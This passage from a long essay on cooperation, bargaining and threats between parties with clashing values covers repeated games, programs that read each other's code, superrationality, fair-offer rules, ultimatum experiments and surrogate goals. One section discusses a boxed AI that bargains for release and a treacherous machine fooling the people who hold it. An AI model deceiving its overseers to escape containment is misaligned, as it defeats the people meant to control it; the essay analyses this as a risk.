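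But too much generosity makes defecting profitable. If Emacs forgives a proportion g of Vi's defections, a Vi club that always defects will average 20g + 7.5(1 − g) points a year in the long run. If g is greater than 0.2, this is more than the 10 points it would get by cooperating, so Emacs can forgive at most one defection in five without making constant defection the better choice.

Honest mistakes are probably more common between actors with different values, because they can disagree about what they promised. The hedonists may sincerely think a lesson on happiness doesn't count as changing anyone's values. Humans should find out what happened before they respond, and say what the hedonists must do for cooperation to resume.

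### When one side may win for good

A threat to refuse cooperation deters defection less if the party making it may soon have nothing left to withhold. Suppose humans and the pleasure side face the same payoffs as the clubs in each round and give the next round a weight of 0.95, above the threshold of 0.8. Suppose also that each round carries a 20 percent chance that one side wins for good and locks in its values. The game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, so the effective weight falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The threat no longer sustains cooperation, because cooperating is worth 10/0.24 = 41.7 points and defecting is worth 20 + 0.76 × 7.5/0.24 = 43.75. If the next round's weight before this risk is 0.95, cooperation can survive a lock-in risk of up to about 16 percent per round.

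These totals leave out the payoffs from final victory or defeat. This assumes that neither those payoffs nor the chance of winning depends on what the sides did earlier, which is optimistic if defecting helps a side win. Suppose victory is worth 1,000 points more than defeat, and defecting while the other side cooperates raises a side's chance of winning that round by one percentage point. Defecting then gains an extra 10 points, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. Cooperation would fail if the lock-in risk exceeded about 6 percent per round.

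The winner might also remember who had cooperated and treat them well. If both sides could count on this, a side that defected and lost would be treated worse after lock-in than if it had cooperated, and cooperation might survive even with an effective weight of 0.76. But the winner has no further rounds to worry about, so the loser would have to rely on the winner's character or on some commitment the winner can't undo.

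Glynatsi and Knight found something similar in tournaments where a match could end after any round. Defecting strategies did better as the chance of ending rose, and were dominant once it reached about 10 percent. In theory, two players who both use permanent refusal could sustain cooperation with those payoffs until the chance of ending reached 50 percent. Defectors probably took over sooner because the field contained many programs they could exploit. When a match ended, both players lost the same future rounds, so the tournaments don't show how a side would behave if it expected to win everything.

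Both sides can reduce the danger by watching each other more closely. Suppose they observe and respond twice as often, so each round is half as long and has half the payoffs, while the overall risk stays the same. The effective weight per round becomes the square root of 0.76, or about 0.87, and cooperation is possible again. This works only if neither side can hide its progress. A side that secretly knows it will win next month has as little reason to cooperate as the buyer who knows that the dealer is dying.

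### Programs that read each other

If two sides meet only once, like humans and the paperclip machine, neither can punish the other later. They could still cooperate if each could see in advance how the other would decide. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a single prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose (*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*).

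Earlier researchers had designed a program, which LaVictoire and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two versions written in different programming languages would defect against each other. A more flexible program might run its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

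FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defecting if it can't. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, it might seem that both could just as well defect, each for lack of proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules this out. It says that if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

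1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other will cooperate.
2. If there were a proof that both cooperate, it would yield a proof about each of them separately.
3. Each FairBot would then have the proof it needs, so both would cooperate.
4. The axioms can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove that both cooperate.
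6. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. Their owners can also want different things, because FairBot checks only what the other program will do. If humans and the paperclip machine each sent a FairBot, two billion people would survive instead of one billion.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this wasteful, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

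To check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system, which adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradiction. It needs this axiom to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But a contradictory system can prove anything, so PrudentBot can show that no such proof exists only by assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

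The table shows what FairBot and PrudentBot do against each opponent.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot by imagining someone with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, so one could describe it as cooperating, yet nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return.

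PrudentBot takes the benefit of CooperateBot's cooperation and gives nothing back, which makes PrudentBot a defector. Treating viruses this way is reasonable, but treating trusting people this way is alarming. LaVictoire and colleagues note that if we cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the dilemma would disappear. But a party can't rely on that change when the other side doesn't care about it. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that refuse to cooperate with DefectBot, so among PrudentBots, a program must refuse to cooperate with defectors to be treated well.

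LaVictoire and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. In their setup, the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability, and the search for proofs could take impossibly long. People can't read each other nearly this well. Governments and companies may be a closer fit, though the researchers don't think the results apply to them in any simple way. An actor might also show one program and run another.

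### Cooperating because others reason alike

People who can't read each other's minds may still know that they think alike. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose once between cooperating and defecting, without consulting anyone. Each choice counted against all nineteen other players, with Axelrod's payoffs in dollars. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get $95.

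Hofstadter hoped that his friends would all cooperate. He argued that if his letter has a rational answer, all rational players will find it, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. The players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers the $57 they get if everyone cooperates to the $19 they get if everyone defects, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called people who reason like this, and who expect others to do so, superrational.

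Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Axelrod defected. The philosopher Dan Dennett cooperated, but only because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another friend cooperated because of a coin flip. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the choice, but defected because he thought nothing he did would affect anyone else.

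Nagel was right that his choice couldn't cause the others to do anything. Hofstadter replied that the choice is still evidence of what they will do, just as your answer to a division problem is evidence of what other people will get. Philosophers disagree about whether people should act on this kind of evidence.

If they should, it matters how alike the players are. Let s be the chance that another player makes the same choice as you. With Axelrod's payoffs, your expected payoff is 3s if you cooperate and s + 5(1 − s) if you defect, so you should cooperate only if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. In the booth example, s would have to be above 90 percent. The chance that two of Hofstadter's friends, picked at random, made the same choice is only about 56 percent. Hofstadter's argument was about ideal reasoners, but his results suggest that even bright, similar people aren't similar enough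 for the argument to work.

A small doubt about whether others will cooperate can also grow. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. You should push if each of the other nineteen has more than about an 11 percent chance of pushing. You may notice yourself hesitating, realise that the others probably are too, and hesitate more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and observed that quick thinkers might fall into it sooner than slow ones.

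In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies Hofstadter's idea to civilisations so far apart that they can never affect each other. He argues that the universe is probably vast and that some of its inhabitants probably think about such problems as we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can either reduce suffering slightly more, for a gain of 1, or help create a happy and artistic society, which people elsewhere with other values would score at 100. Far away, an art lover whose world is already full of art could easily relieve much suffering there. If the two reason alike, the suffering-reducer's choice to help others is evidence that the art lover will do the same.

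Oesterheld's version of the twenty-player game shows why the number of players matters. Each player can give every other player $2 or keep $5. If your cooperating is evidence that raises the probability of each of the nineteen others cooperating by d, your expected gain from them is 19 × $2 × d, which exceeds $5 once d is above about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, a d of a few millionths would be enough. In a vast universe, even a very weak link between people's choices can therefore be worth acting on, if this kind of evidence should count at all.

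This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on anyone returning favours directly. Oesterheld argues that you should help superrational actors who can't help you, because your choice may be linked to the choices of others who can. He recommends that all of them try to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. They would also have to care about what happens in distant places and guess the values of people they will never observe. He thinks the argument makes little difference on Earth, because we usually have much better evidence of what other people will do than our own decisions provide.

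### Becoming someone others can trust

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that cooperation is rational even for people who care nothing for one another and don't reason alike. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves their aims best at the time, even if that means breaking a promise. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people who seem likely to keep them too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would.

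In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. On this argument, it is also rational to act on the disposition once one has acquired it.

The argument depends on how well people can judge each other's character. Suppose people meet at random and play the booth game once. Half are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 90 percent of the time and otherwise don't cooperate. The other half are straightforward maximisers, who fool a constrained maximiser 10 percent of the time. A constrained maximiser then averages 7.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.125 points, and a straightforward maximiser averages 7.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 12.5 = 8.125. If straightforward maximisers succeed in fooling constrained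 maximisers only 5 percent of the time, they average about 7.8 points and constrained maximisers average 8.375. If they succeed more than 10 percent of the time, straightforward maximisers average more than constrained maximisers.

Refusing to cooperate with defectors is essential here, because a person who cooperated with everyone in this half-and-half population would average only 10 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, even if all the constrained maximisers cooperated in return.

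Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above fixed the proportions of honest people and cheats, so a newcomer could compare the two scores and choose. If everyone chooses at once, each person's best disposition depends on what the others adopt, and if everyone is a cheat, nobody has a reason to be the first honest person.

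A disposition can also be useful to have but foolish to act on. Someone with a terrible temper may get the best parking spaces because other drivers are afraid to argue, but that doesn't make it rational to start a fistfight with a driver who isn't afraid. Similarly, once another person has relied on your honesty and done their part, a straightforward maximiser would say that honesty has served its purpose. Gauthier needs a reason for you to stay honest other than the benefits you have already received.

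Even if the argument works, it gives you no reason to keep your word to anyone who has nothing to offer you. A powerful civilisation of constrained maximisers could be completely fair to its equals and still do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### When the other side would do the same anyway

Programs that read each other and people who reason alike can cooperate in a single encounter because each side's choice is linked to the other's. The AI researcher Nate Soares objects that people often forget this condition when they hear that sophisticated reasoners cooperate in one-off dilemmas. They conclude that an advanced machine with alien values might leave humans a few galaxies out of general cooperativeness. Soares argues that such a machine would cooperate only when doing so served its goals. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does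 the same thing either way.

Hofstadter makes the same point about repeated games. If the other player has fixed all their moves in advance, you should defect every time, whatever those moves are.

Soares applies this to a paperclip machine locked in a box, which promises the humans holding the key half the universe if they let it out. They study it, decide there is a 50 percent chance that it will keep its promise, and release it because they expect a quarter of the universe on average. Soares thinks this is a fatal mistake. They would also have released a treacherous machine that looked the same to them, and it would keep the whole universe instead of half, so the machine loses nothing by being treacherous.

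Suppose humans release an honest machine with probability a and a treacherous one with probability b. The honest machine can expect a/2 of the universe, because it gives half away, and the treacherous one can expect b. Honesty is the better strategy only if a is more than twice b, so humans who release 90 percent of honest machines must catch more than 55 percent of treacherous ones. A treacherous machine has a strong incentive to fool them and may be far cleverer than they are. Soares adds that anyone who understood a machine's mind well enough to catch it could probably build one that wanted to help people, and wouldn't need to bargain.

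His conclusion seems right for machines that humans haven't built yet. It is less useful for a party that already exists, such as aliens, because humans can't choose which aliens they meet. Humans would still have to ask whether anything they do affects how the aliens will behave.

The Babyeaters gained nothing by refusing, because the Super Happies planned the same changes and the same compensation either way. Refusing could have protected them only if the Super Happies had needed something from them.

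## How should one answer unfair terms and threats?

The other side may offer you very little even when it needs your agreement. If you refuse every offer you consider unfair, you'll lose many good deals, because honest people disagree about what is fair. If you accept anything better than no deal, others will learn to offer you almost nothing. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed an intermediate rule, under which you may accept less than your fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for it.

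Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two players who can read each other's code. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose you discover that the other player will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and the other player would get 14. This is better for you than 8, but if you accept, no player who can read your code has any reason to offer you 12. Yudkowsky thinks you should plainly refuse.

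The choice is harder if the other player sincerely believes that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting those terms would reward players for holding convenient opinions. You could instead accept 10 for you and 11 for the other player. It would then get less than the 12 it would have had on your terms, so it wouldn't gain from its opinion. The other player can accept for the same reason, since you would get less than the 11 it considers fair for you. You could reach these averages with a lottery that gives a 45 percent chance of cooperating throughout, a 20 percent chance of the 9–14 deal and a 35 percent chance of defecting throughout.

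Yudkowsky suggests preparing a list of fallback deals. If 100 each is fair, the next deal might give you 98 and the other side 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. The other side also gets less with each step. If both sides prepare such lists, they should find a deal both can accept unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness.

### Accepting by chance

Often there is only one offer, and you can't adjust it. Yudkowsky later described a version of the rule for such cases, in which you accept an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the other side expects less from it than from a fair one. Suppose you think a fair deal would give each side 10, and the other side offers 15 for itself and 4 for you. If you accept with a probability just under two thirds, it can expect just under 10. You can expect about 2.7, whereas refusing would give you nothing.

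The table applies this to splitting $10, assuming that both sides get nothing if you refuse and that you think $5 each is fair.

| Offer to you | Accept with a probability just under | You can expect about |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 |

In every row the proposer expects slightly less than $5. You can make your probability of accepting a little lower for worse offers, so that a greedier proposer expects less. Nobody needs to be angry when a deal fails, because the other side may have made an honest mistake.

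You should refuse an unfair offer more often if the proposer would get something without a deal. Let x be what the offer gives the proposer, f what you think is fair for the proposer, and d what the proposer gets if you refuse. You should accept with a probability below (f − d)/(x − d).

Suppose the pleasure side offers humans full conversion, future Y, and humans think the hybrid Z would be fair. Y is worth 1 to the pleasure side and Z 0.8. If refusal leaves the pleasure side with 0, humans should accept with a probability below 0.8. If refusal leaves it with 0.75, the limit falls to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The limit also depends on what humans consider fair. If they instead treated the Nash solution as fair in the second case, which gives the pleasure side 0.875, the limit would be 0.5.

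These figures are only upper limits. The person offered $4 gains something whenever she accepts, but humans value Y at 0, so they gain nothing by accepting it even if refusal also leaves them with 0. If refusal leaves them with more than 0, they should never accept Y. Accepting with some probability makes more sense when the offer contains something humans want, such as the earlier lottery between Y and Z, which is worth 0.92 to the pleasure side and 0.28 to humans. If refusal leaves both sides with nothing, humans could accept that lottery with a probability just under 87 percent, which gives them an expected value of about 0.24.

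### Rolling dice over a permanent change

If humans really value the lottery at 0.28, the fact that it could bring permanent change is not by itself a reason to reject it, because that utility score already accounts for how much they fear a bad result. Refusing for certain is also a gamble when the alternative is a war.

Repetition is a more serious problem, because a proposer can make the offer again after each refusal, but humans can't take back their consent once they have converted. If they accept with a probability of 20 percent each time, the chance that they have converted after ten proposals is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. To prevent this, humans would have to randomise once and apply the result to every later version of the offer. They would also need a way to recognise the offer when someone else made it under another name.

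Mistakes are also harder to correct. Someone who misjudges a fair price can do better next time, but converted humans would no longer see their choice as a mistake. The original version of the rule is therefore safer here than the version with dice. Humans can respond to an unfair proposal by agreeing to a smaller deal that is worse for both sides than a fair one but leaves their values unchanged.

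### Fair sets and wasted gains

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant extended Yudkowsky's rule to any number of players in *Cooperative Oracles*. Each player has a "fair set" of all outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome in everyone's fair set that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off or leaving someone's fair set.

This works only if there is a shared outcome to choose. Garrabrant guarantees one by requiring that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that would leave it unexploited by its own standards, and that these responses vary smoothly enough with the others' behaviour. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the fair sets overlap. This is a substantial requirement, since the Babyeaters, for example, had no such response to the Super Happies.

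In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players each choose how often to cooperate. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each feels entitled to cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 units short of 0.8. The best outcome both accept has each cooperating about 77 percent of the time and getting about 0.77. Both would have been better off if neither had felt entitled to more than the other.

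Critics can fairly object that the rule wastes value even when everyone is honest. In the four-round game, the players could have settled on 11 for you and 12 for the other player, which gives each exactly what the other thinks it deserves. Both would get more than the 10 and 11 they get under the rule. But the other player would then get 12 however large a share it claimed, so it would lose nothing by claiming more, and a slightly spiteful player would do so. A small penalty for disagreement removes that temptation, and the penalty can be smaller the better the players understand each other.

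The penalty also depends on how many others give in. Suppose a proposer keeps $6 of the $10 and one responder in ten accepts anything. To make the demand unprofitable, the rest must then accept it less than 81 percent of the time, instead of less than 83 percent. If more than five in six responders accept anything, the demand is profitable even if everyone else refuses it.

You also need to know what the deal is worth to the other side. A proposer that hides half its profit will make an unfair offer look fair. One that can get the same terms elsewhere loses little when you refuse, perhaps too little for your refusal to matter.

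### How people answer low offers

Economists have studied take-it-or-leave-it offers using the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest one possible.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the sums to be divided were 4 or 10 German marks, and the 21 proposers offered 37 percent on average, with seven offering half. A week later, with some experience, they offered 32 percent on average, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

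Thirty years of further experiments have confirmed that people don't play for money alone. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that average offers are usually 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and that responders reject low offers often enough that making one is unprofitable. Ideas of fairness also depend on how people got their roles. When experimenters auctioned the roles and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, proposers offered about a third instead of half.

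These experiments mostly used students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes of one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The table gives some of their results.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
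|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camp (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Henrich and colleagues attribute much of this variation to daily life. Average offers were higher in societies where people relied more on markets and gained more by working together, and these two factors accounted for 68 percent of the variation between societies. The Ache offered about half even though nobody punished low offers. Their hunters customarily leave meat at the edge of camp, where others find it and share it out.

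The Au and Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a gift commits a person to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position. Anyone offered a utopia by a much stronger party has reason to be similarly cautious.

Henrich and colleagues put the chance of rejection in industrial societies at 40 to 60 percent for offers below 20 percent. A proposer who tried to keep 80 percent of the sum would then expect to get only 32 to 48 percent of it, less than by offering half. Yudkowsky's rule would also make an unfair offer worth less to the proposer than an even split. Proposers face much the same incentives when some people accept a bad offer and others reject it, even though people don't decide at random.

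The experiments also show how many deals honest disagreement might prevent. Suppose a proposer who thinks 26 percent is a normal offer meets a responder who thinks half is fair and follows the rule. The proposer would keep 74 percent, so the responder should accept with a probability below 0.5/0.74, or about 68 percent. They would lose almost a third of their deals even though neither was trying to cheat. However, the experiments involved small sums that people could afford to lose, so they are weak evidence of whether people would give up a whole future to punish an unfair offer.

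### Offers and threats

If you refuse an unfair offer, you are left where you would have been without it, but someone who threatens you says they will make things worse for you if you refuse, usually at some loss to themselves. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources that she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

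One way to tell whether Alice is extorting something from Bob is to ask whether she would do the same thing if he could never hear about it. If she wouldn't, it is extortion. By this test, the Super Happies weren't extorting anything when they planned to alter the Babyeaters, because they wanted the change for its own sake. In Ord's example, a man starts eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. This comes close to a threat, although he would call it a trade.

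The chance rule also applies to threats. Suppose you and another driver are heading for each other. If both of you swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If you crash, each gets −100. You could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of you 2 on average. Instead, the other driver throws away the steering wheel. By the earlier formula, you should swerve with a probability below 102/105, or about 97 percent.

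| Your policy | You expect | The other driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | 5 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | −3.97 | 1.85 |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 |

In a game of chicken, a crash would hurt the other driver so much that you can give in nearly every time and still make the threat unprofitable. Most extortionists would lose less by carrying out their threats. If Alice would gain 10 when Bob pays and lose only 1 when she carries out her threat, Bob can pay at most one time in 11 without making the threat profitable. If he doesn't know how much she would lose, he should refuse.

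Refusing to give in to threats deters them only if the people who might make them expect the refusal. In a game of chicken, if the other driver has already thrown away the steering wheel, refusing to swerve only causes a crash. Likewise, if Bob secretly resolves never to give in, Alice will still make her threat, and the animals will suffer. He needs to make his policy known in advance and stick to it when threatened.

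You have a reason to refuse a threat even when the threatener can no longer back down, provided that others could have foreseen your refusal. Refusing won't change what this threatener does, but if you gave in to everyone who had committed irrevocably to a threat, committing irrevocably would be an excellent strategy. The case for refusing is much weaker if the threatener committed years ago without knowing anything about you.

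### Racing to commit first

A party that can commit to a demand has an incentive to do so before the other side does. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. If neither commits, they take 50 each. If one commits to demanding 60 and the other sees this, the other accepts 40. If both commit to demanding 60 before seeing the other's commitment, they fight and get nothing.

If each party locks in a demand for 60 with a probability of 20 percent, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. They then fight in 4 percent of cases, and each gets 48 on average instead of 50. The result is worse if each underestimates how likely the other is to commit. Each also has a reason to commit before thinking carefully, and even to avoid learning whether the other has committed, since knowing that it had would be a reason to give way.

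A party can weaken this incentive by treating a demand for 60 the same way however early the other side made it. If it accepts such demands with a probability below five sixths, the other side expects less than 50 and gains nothing by moving first. But like refusing threats, this can fail when the other side commits to demanding 60 because it wrongly expects everyone it meets to give way. The other side might even see its own refusal to compromise as a defence against exploitation. The rule can deter rivals who anticipate it, but it can't stop two parties from making incompatible commitments before they know each other.

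This matters because Forethought's hopes for the long-run future depend heavily on trade. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of all resources are used to carry out threats, and that each of these units does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The future would then be worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 of what it could have been. At 100 times as much harm, it would be slightly worse than nothing. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in general terms.

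The damage from threats depends on how one weighs good and bad. Forethought thinks a mostly great future would still be likely if value has an upper limit, good and bad are added together, and bad things don't count much more than good ones. If good and bad are counted separately and each has a limit, the future could reach both limits and be worth nothing overall, or less than nothing if the limit on bad is larger than the limit on good. Threats can also do harm without being carried out. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this.

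### Giving threats a harmless target

Even if threats are hard to prevent, one may be able to make them less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Oesterheld with a 2016 proposal for doing this. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* illustrates the proposal with another Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her.

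Alice therefore adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. She comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because the idea of the sphere horrifies her. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing someone.

The goal has to meet several conditions:

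- It must hardly ever matter in ordinary life, which is why Baumann chooses such an unlikely object.
- Bob must not be able to attack both goals at once, so "prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate.
- Larger spheres should horrify Alice more. Bob can then raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
- Threats against the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threats against her life. If they are less attractive, he may threaten her life after all or punish her for making the change, and if they are more attractive, she will receive more threats.
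- Bob must believe that Alice really cares. Once she does, she has a reason to hide it, so she should announce the change before making it.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each kind of threat is, which makes the fourth condition hard to meet. He thinks advanced machines could adopt surrogate goals more easily than people, because designers could build the goals in and other machines might be able to inspect them.

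Adopting a surrogate goal changes Alice's values, although she chooses it based on her present values and keeps everything she already cared about. The new goal may also be unstable. Once she truly dreads the sphere, she has a reason to get rid of that dread, or to adopt a second surrogate goal that protects her from threats to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals, but this would make it harder to correct a mistake.

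Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Two rivals might keep all their demands but agree to do something less destructive than fighting if those demands clash. They don't need to agree on what is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study such improvements when the parties can check afterwards whether commitments were kept, and find that even deciding whether one exists can be computationally hard.

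A milder fallback helps only if it doesn't encourage greater demands. Suppose two parties dividing 100 units agree that each will take 40 if both lock in demands for 60, leaving 20 unused. If each still locks in 60 only 20 percent of the time, their average rises from 48 to 49.6. But locking in 60 is now never worse than staying flexible, since it gives 60 instead of 50 against a flexible rival and 40 either way against a rigid one. Both will therefore lock in 60 and end up with 40 each. To prevent this, the parties would have to settle their demands as if a clash still meant a fight.

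### The star at Huygens

Akon's crew answered the Super Happies' offer by pretending to accept it and then destroying a star, killing 15 billion people. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't support this very well. Humans may have been right to think the terms unfair, and the explosion did leave the Super Happies with less than a fair deal would have given them. But nobody on the ship first told the Super Happies what terms humans would consider fair, and the crew didn't know whether a smaller deal was possible.

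The explosion also could not deter the Super Happies, because they had no idea that humans would do such a thing and so had no reason to offer better terms. They wanted to end human pain for its own sake, and were not threatening to do something they would otherwise have avoided. If the crew had announced that it would destroy the star unless the aliens improved their offer, the crew would have been making a threat. The threat might have led to milder terms, or the much stronger aliens might have stopped the ship before it could act.

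The crew could still defend the explosion as a way to protect everyone else. Suppose humanity numbered 150 billion, including the people of Huygens. If every life counts equally, killing 15 billion people to prevent conversion would be justified only if conversion were more than a tenth as bad as death. Someone who thinks conversion would destroy nearly everything that matters in human life could accept that calculation, while the readers who preferred the Normal Ending would reject it.

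The Super Happies could have made the choice much less terrible by committing to alter their own empathy, rather than alter humans, whenever talks failed. Humans could then have refused the offer without blowing up a star.

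## Can rival visions of the future coexist without merging?

If the Super Happies had altered their own empathy, the two species could have gone separate ways, each with its own values and neither approving of the other. Political philosophers have proposed similar arrangements for human communities, in which people with rival ideals live apart under rules that keep them from attacking one another.

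### Many communities instead of one utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that no single society could be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and a minimal state keeps the peace between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, communities may recruit members, and people may join or leave freely. A commune could ban private property as long as nobody was forced to live there.

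Nozick argues mainly that we know too little to design a utopia. He imagined cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asked whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. Under his framework, people can try out different communities, and the ones that suit nobody lose their members.

He began with a fantasy in which people create worlds by imagining them. The inhabitants can imagine worlds too, and can leave for one they like better. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. Bader notes in *The framework for utopia* that people can't be allowed to specify the inhabitants' preferences when they imagine a world, because they could then make any world stable by filling it with people who think it is the best one. The Super Happies' offer does what this restriction forbids, since they would make people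 content with their world by changing the people.

Bader also says that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, are hard to leave and affect each other. A farmer who would lose his land by leaving may stay in a village he dislikes, so members may be unhappy even in a community that nobody leaves.

In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) bases a free society on freedom of association. He rejects a hierarchy with one authority at the top in favour of many competing and overlapping jurisdictions, which he compares to islands. The Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) describes him as sympathetic to some forms of anarchism but willing to allow the state some role.

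Critics worry that some of the islands would be cruel. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, warns that without effective exit rights or any regulation, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes. Kukathas replies that states have often made things worse by intervening. Norton thinks a liberal state should at least ensure that people who leave a group can find another way to support themselves. The political theorist William Galston likewise requires that members have an effective right to leave, not just a formal one, according to a review of *Liberal Pluralism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his view, people may choose narrow and unfree lives for themselves but may not force others into them.

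### Alexander's archipelago

The American blogger Scott Alexander developed a more detailed version in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He starts from a problem with letting people make their own choices. A dieter is free to refuse a doughnut, but refusing is much harder if colleagues keep leaving open boxes in the staff room. Yet if a government can ban anything that indirectly harms society, every group will try to ban what it dislikes.

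In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, radical capitalists and dieters each settle an island and make their own rules. A common government called UniGov has a few tasks:

- It keeps an army to stop any community from invading another.
- It stops communities from harming others indirectly, for example through carbon emissions.
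- It prevents communities from broadcasting to islands that don't want to hear from them.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and punishes communities that try to stop them.

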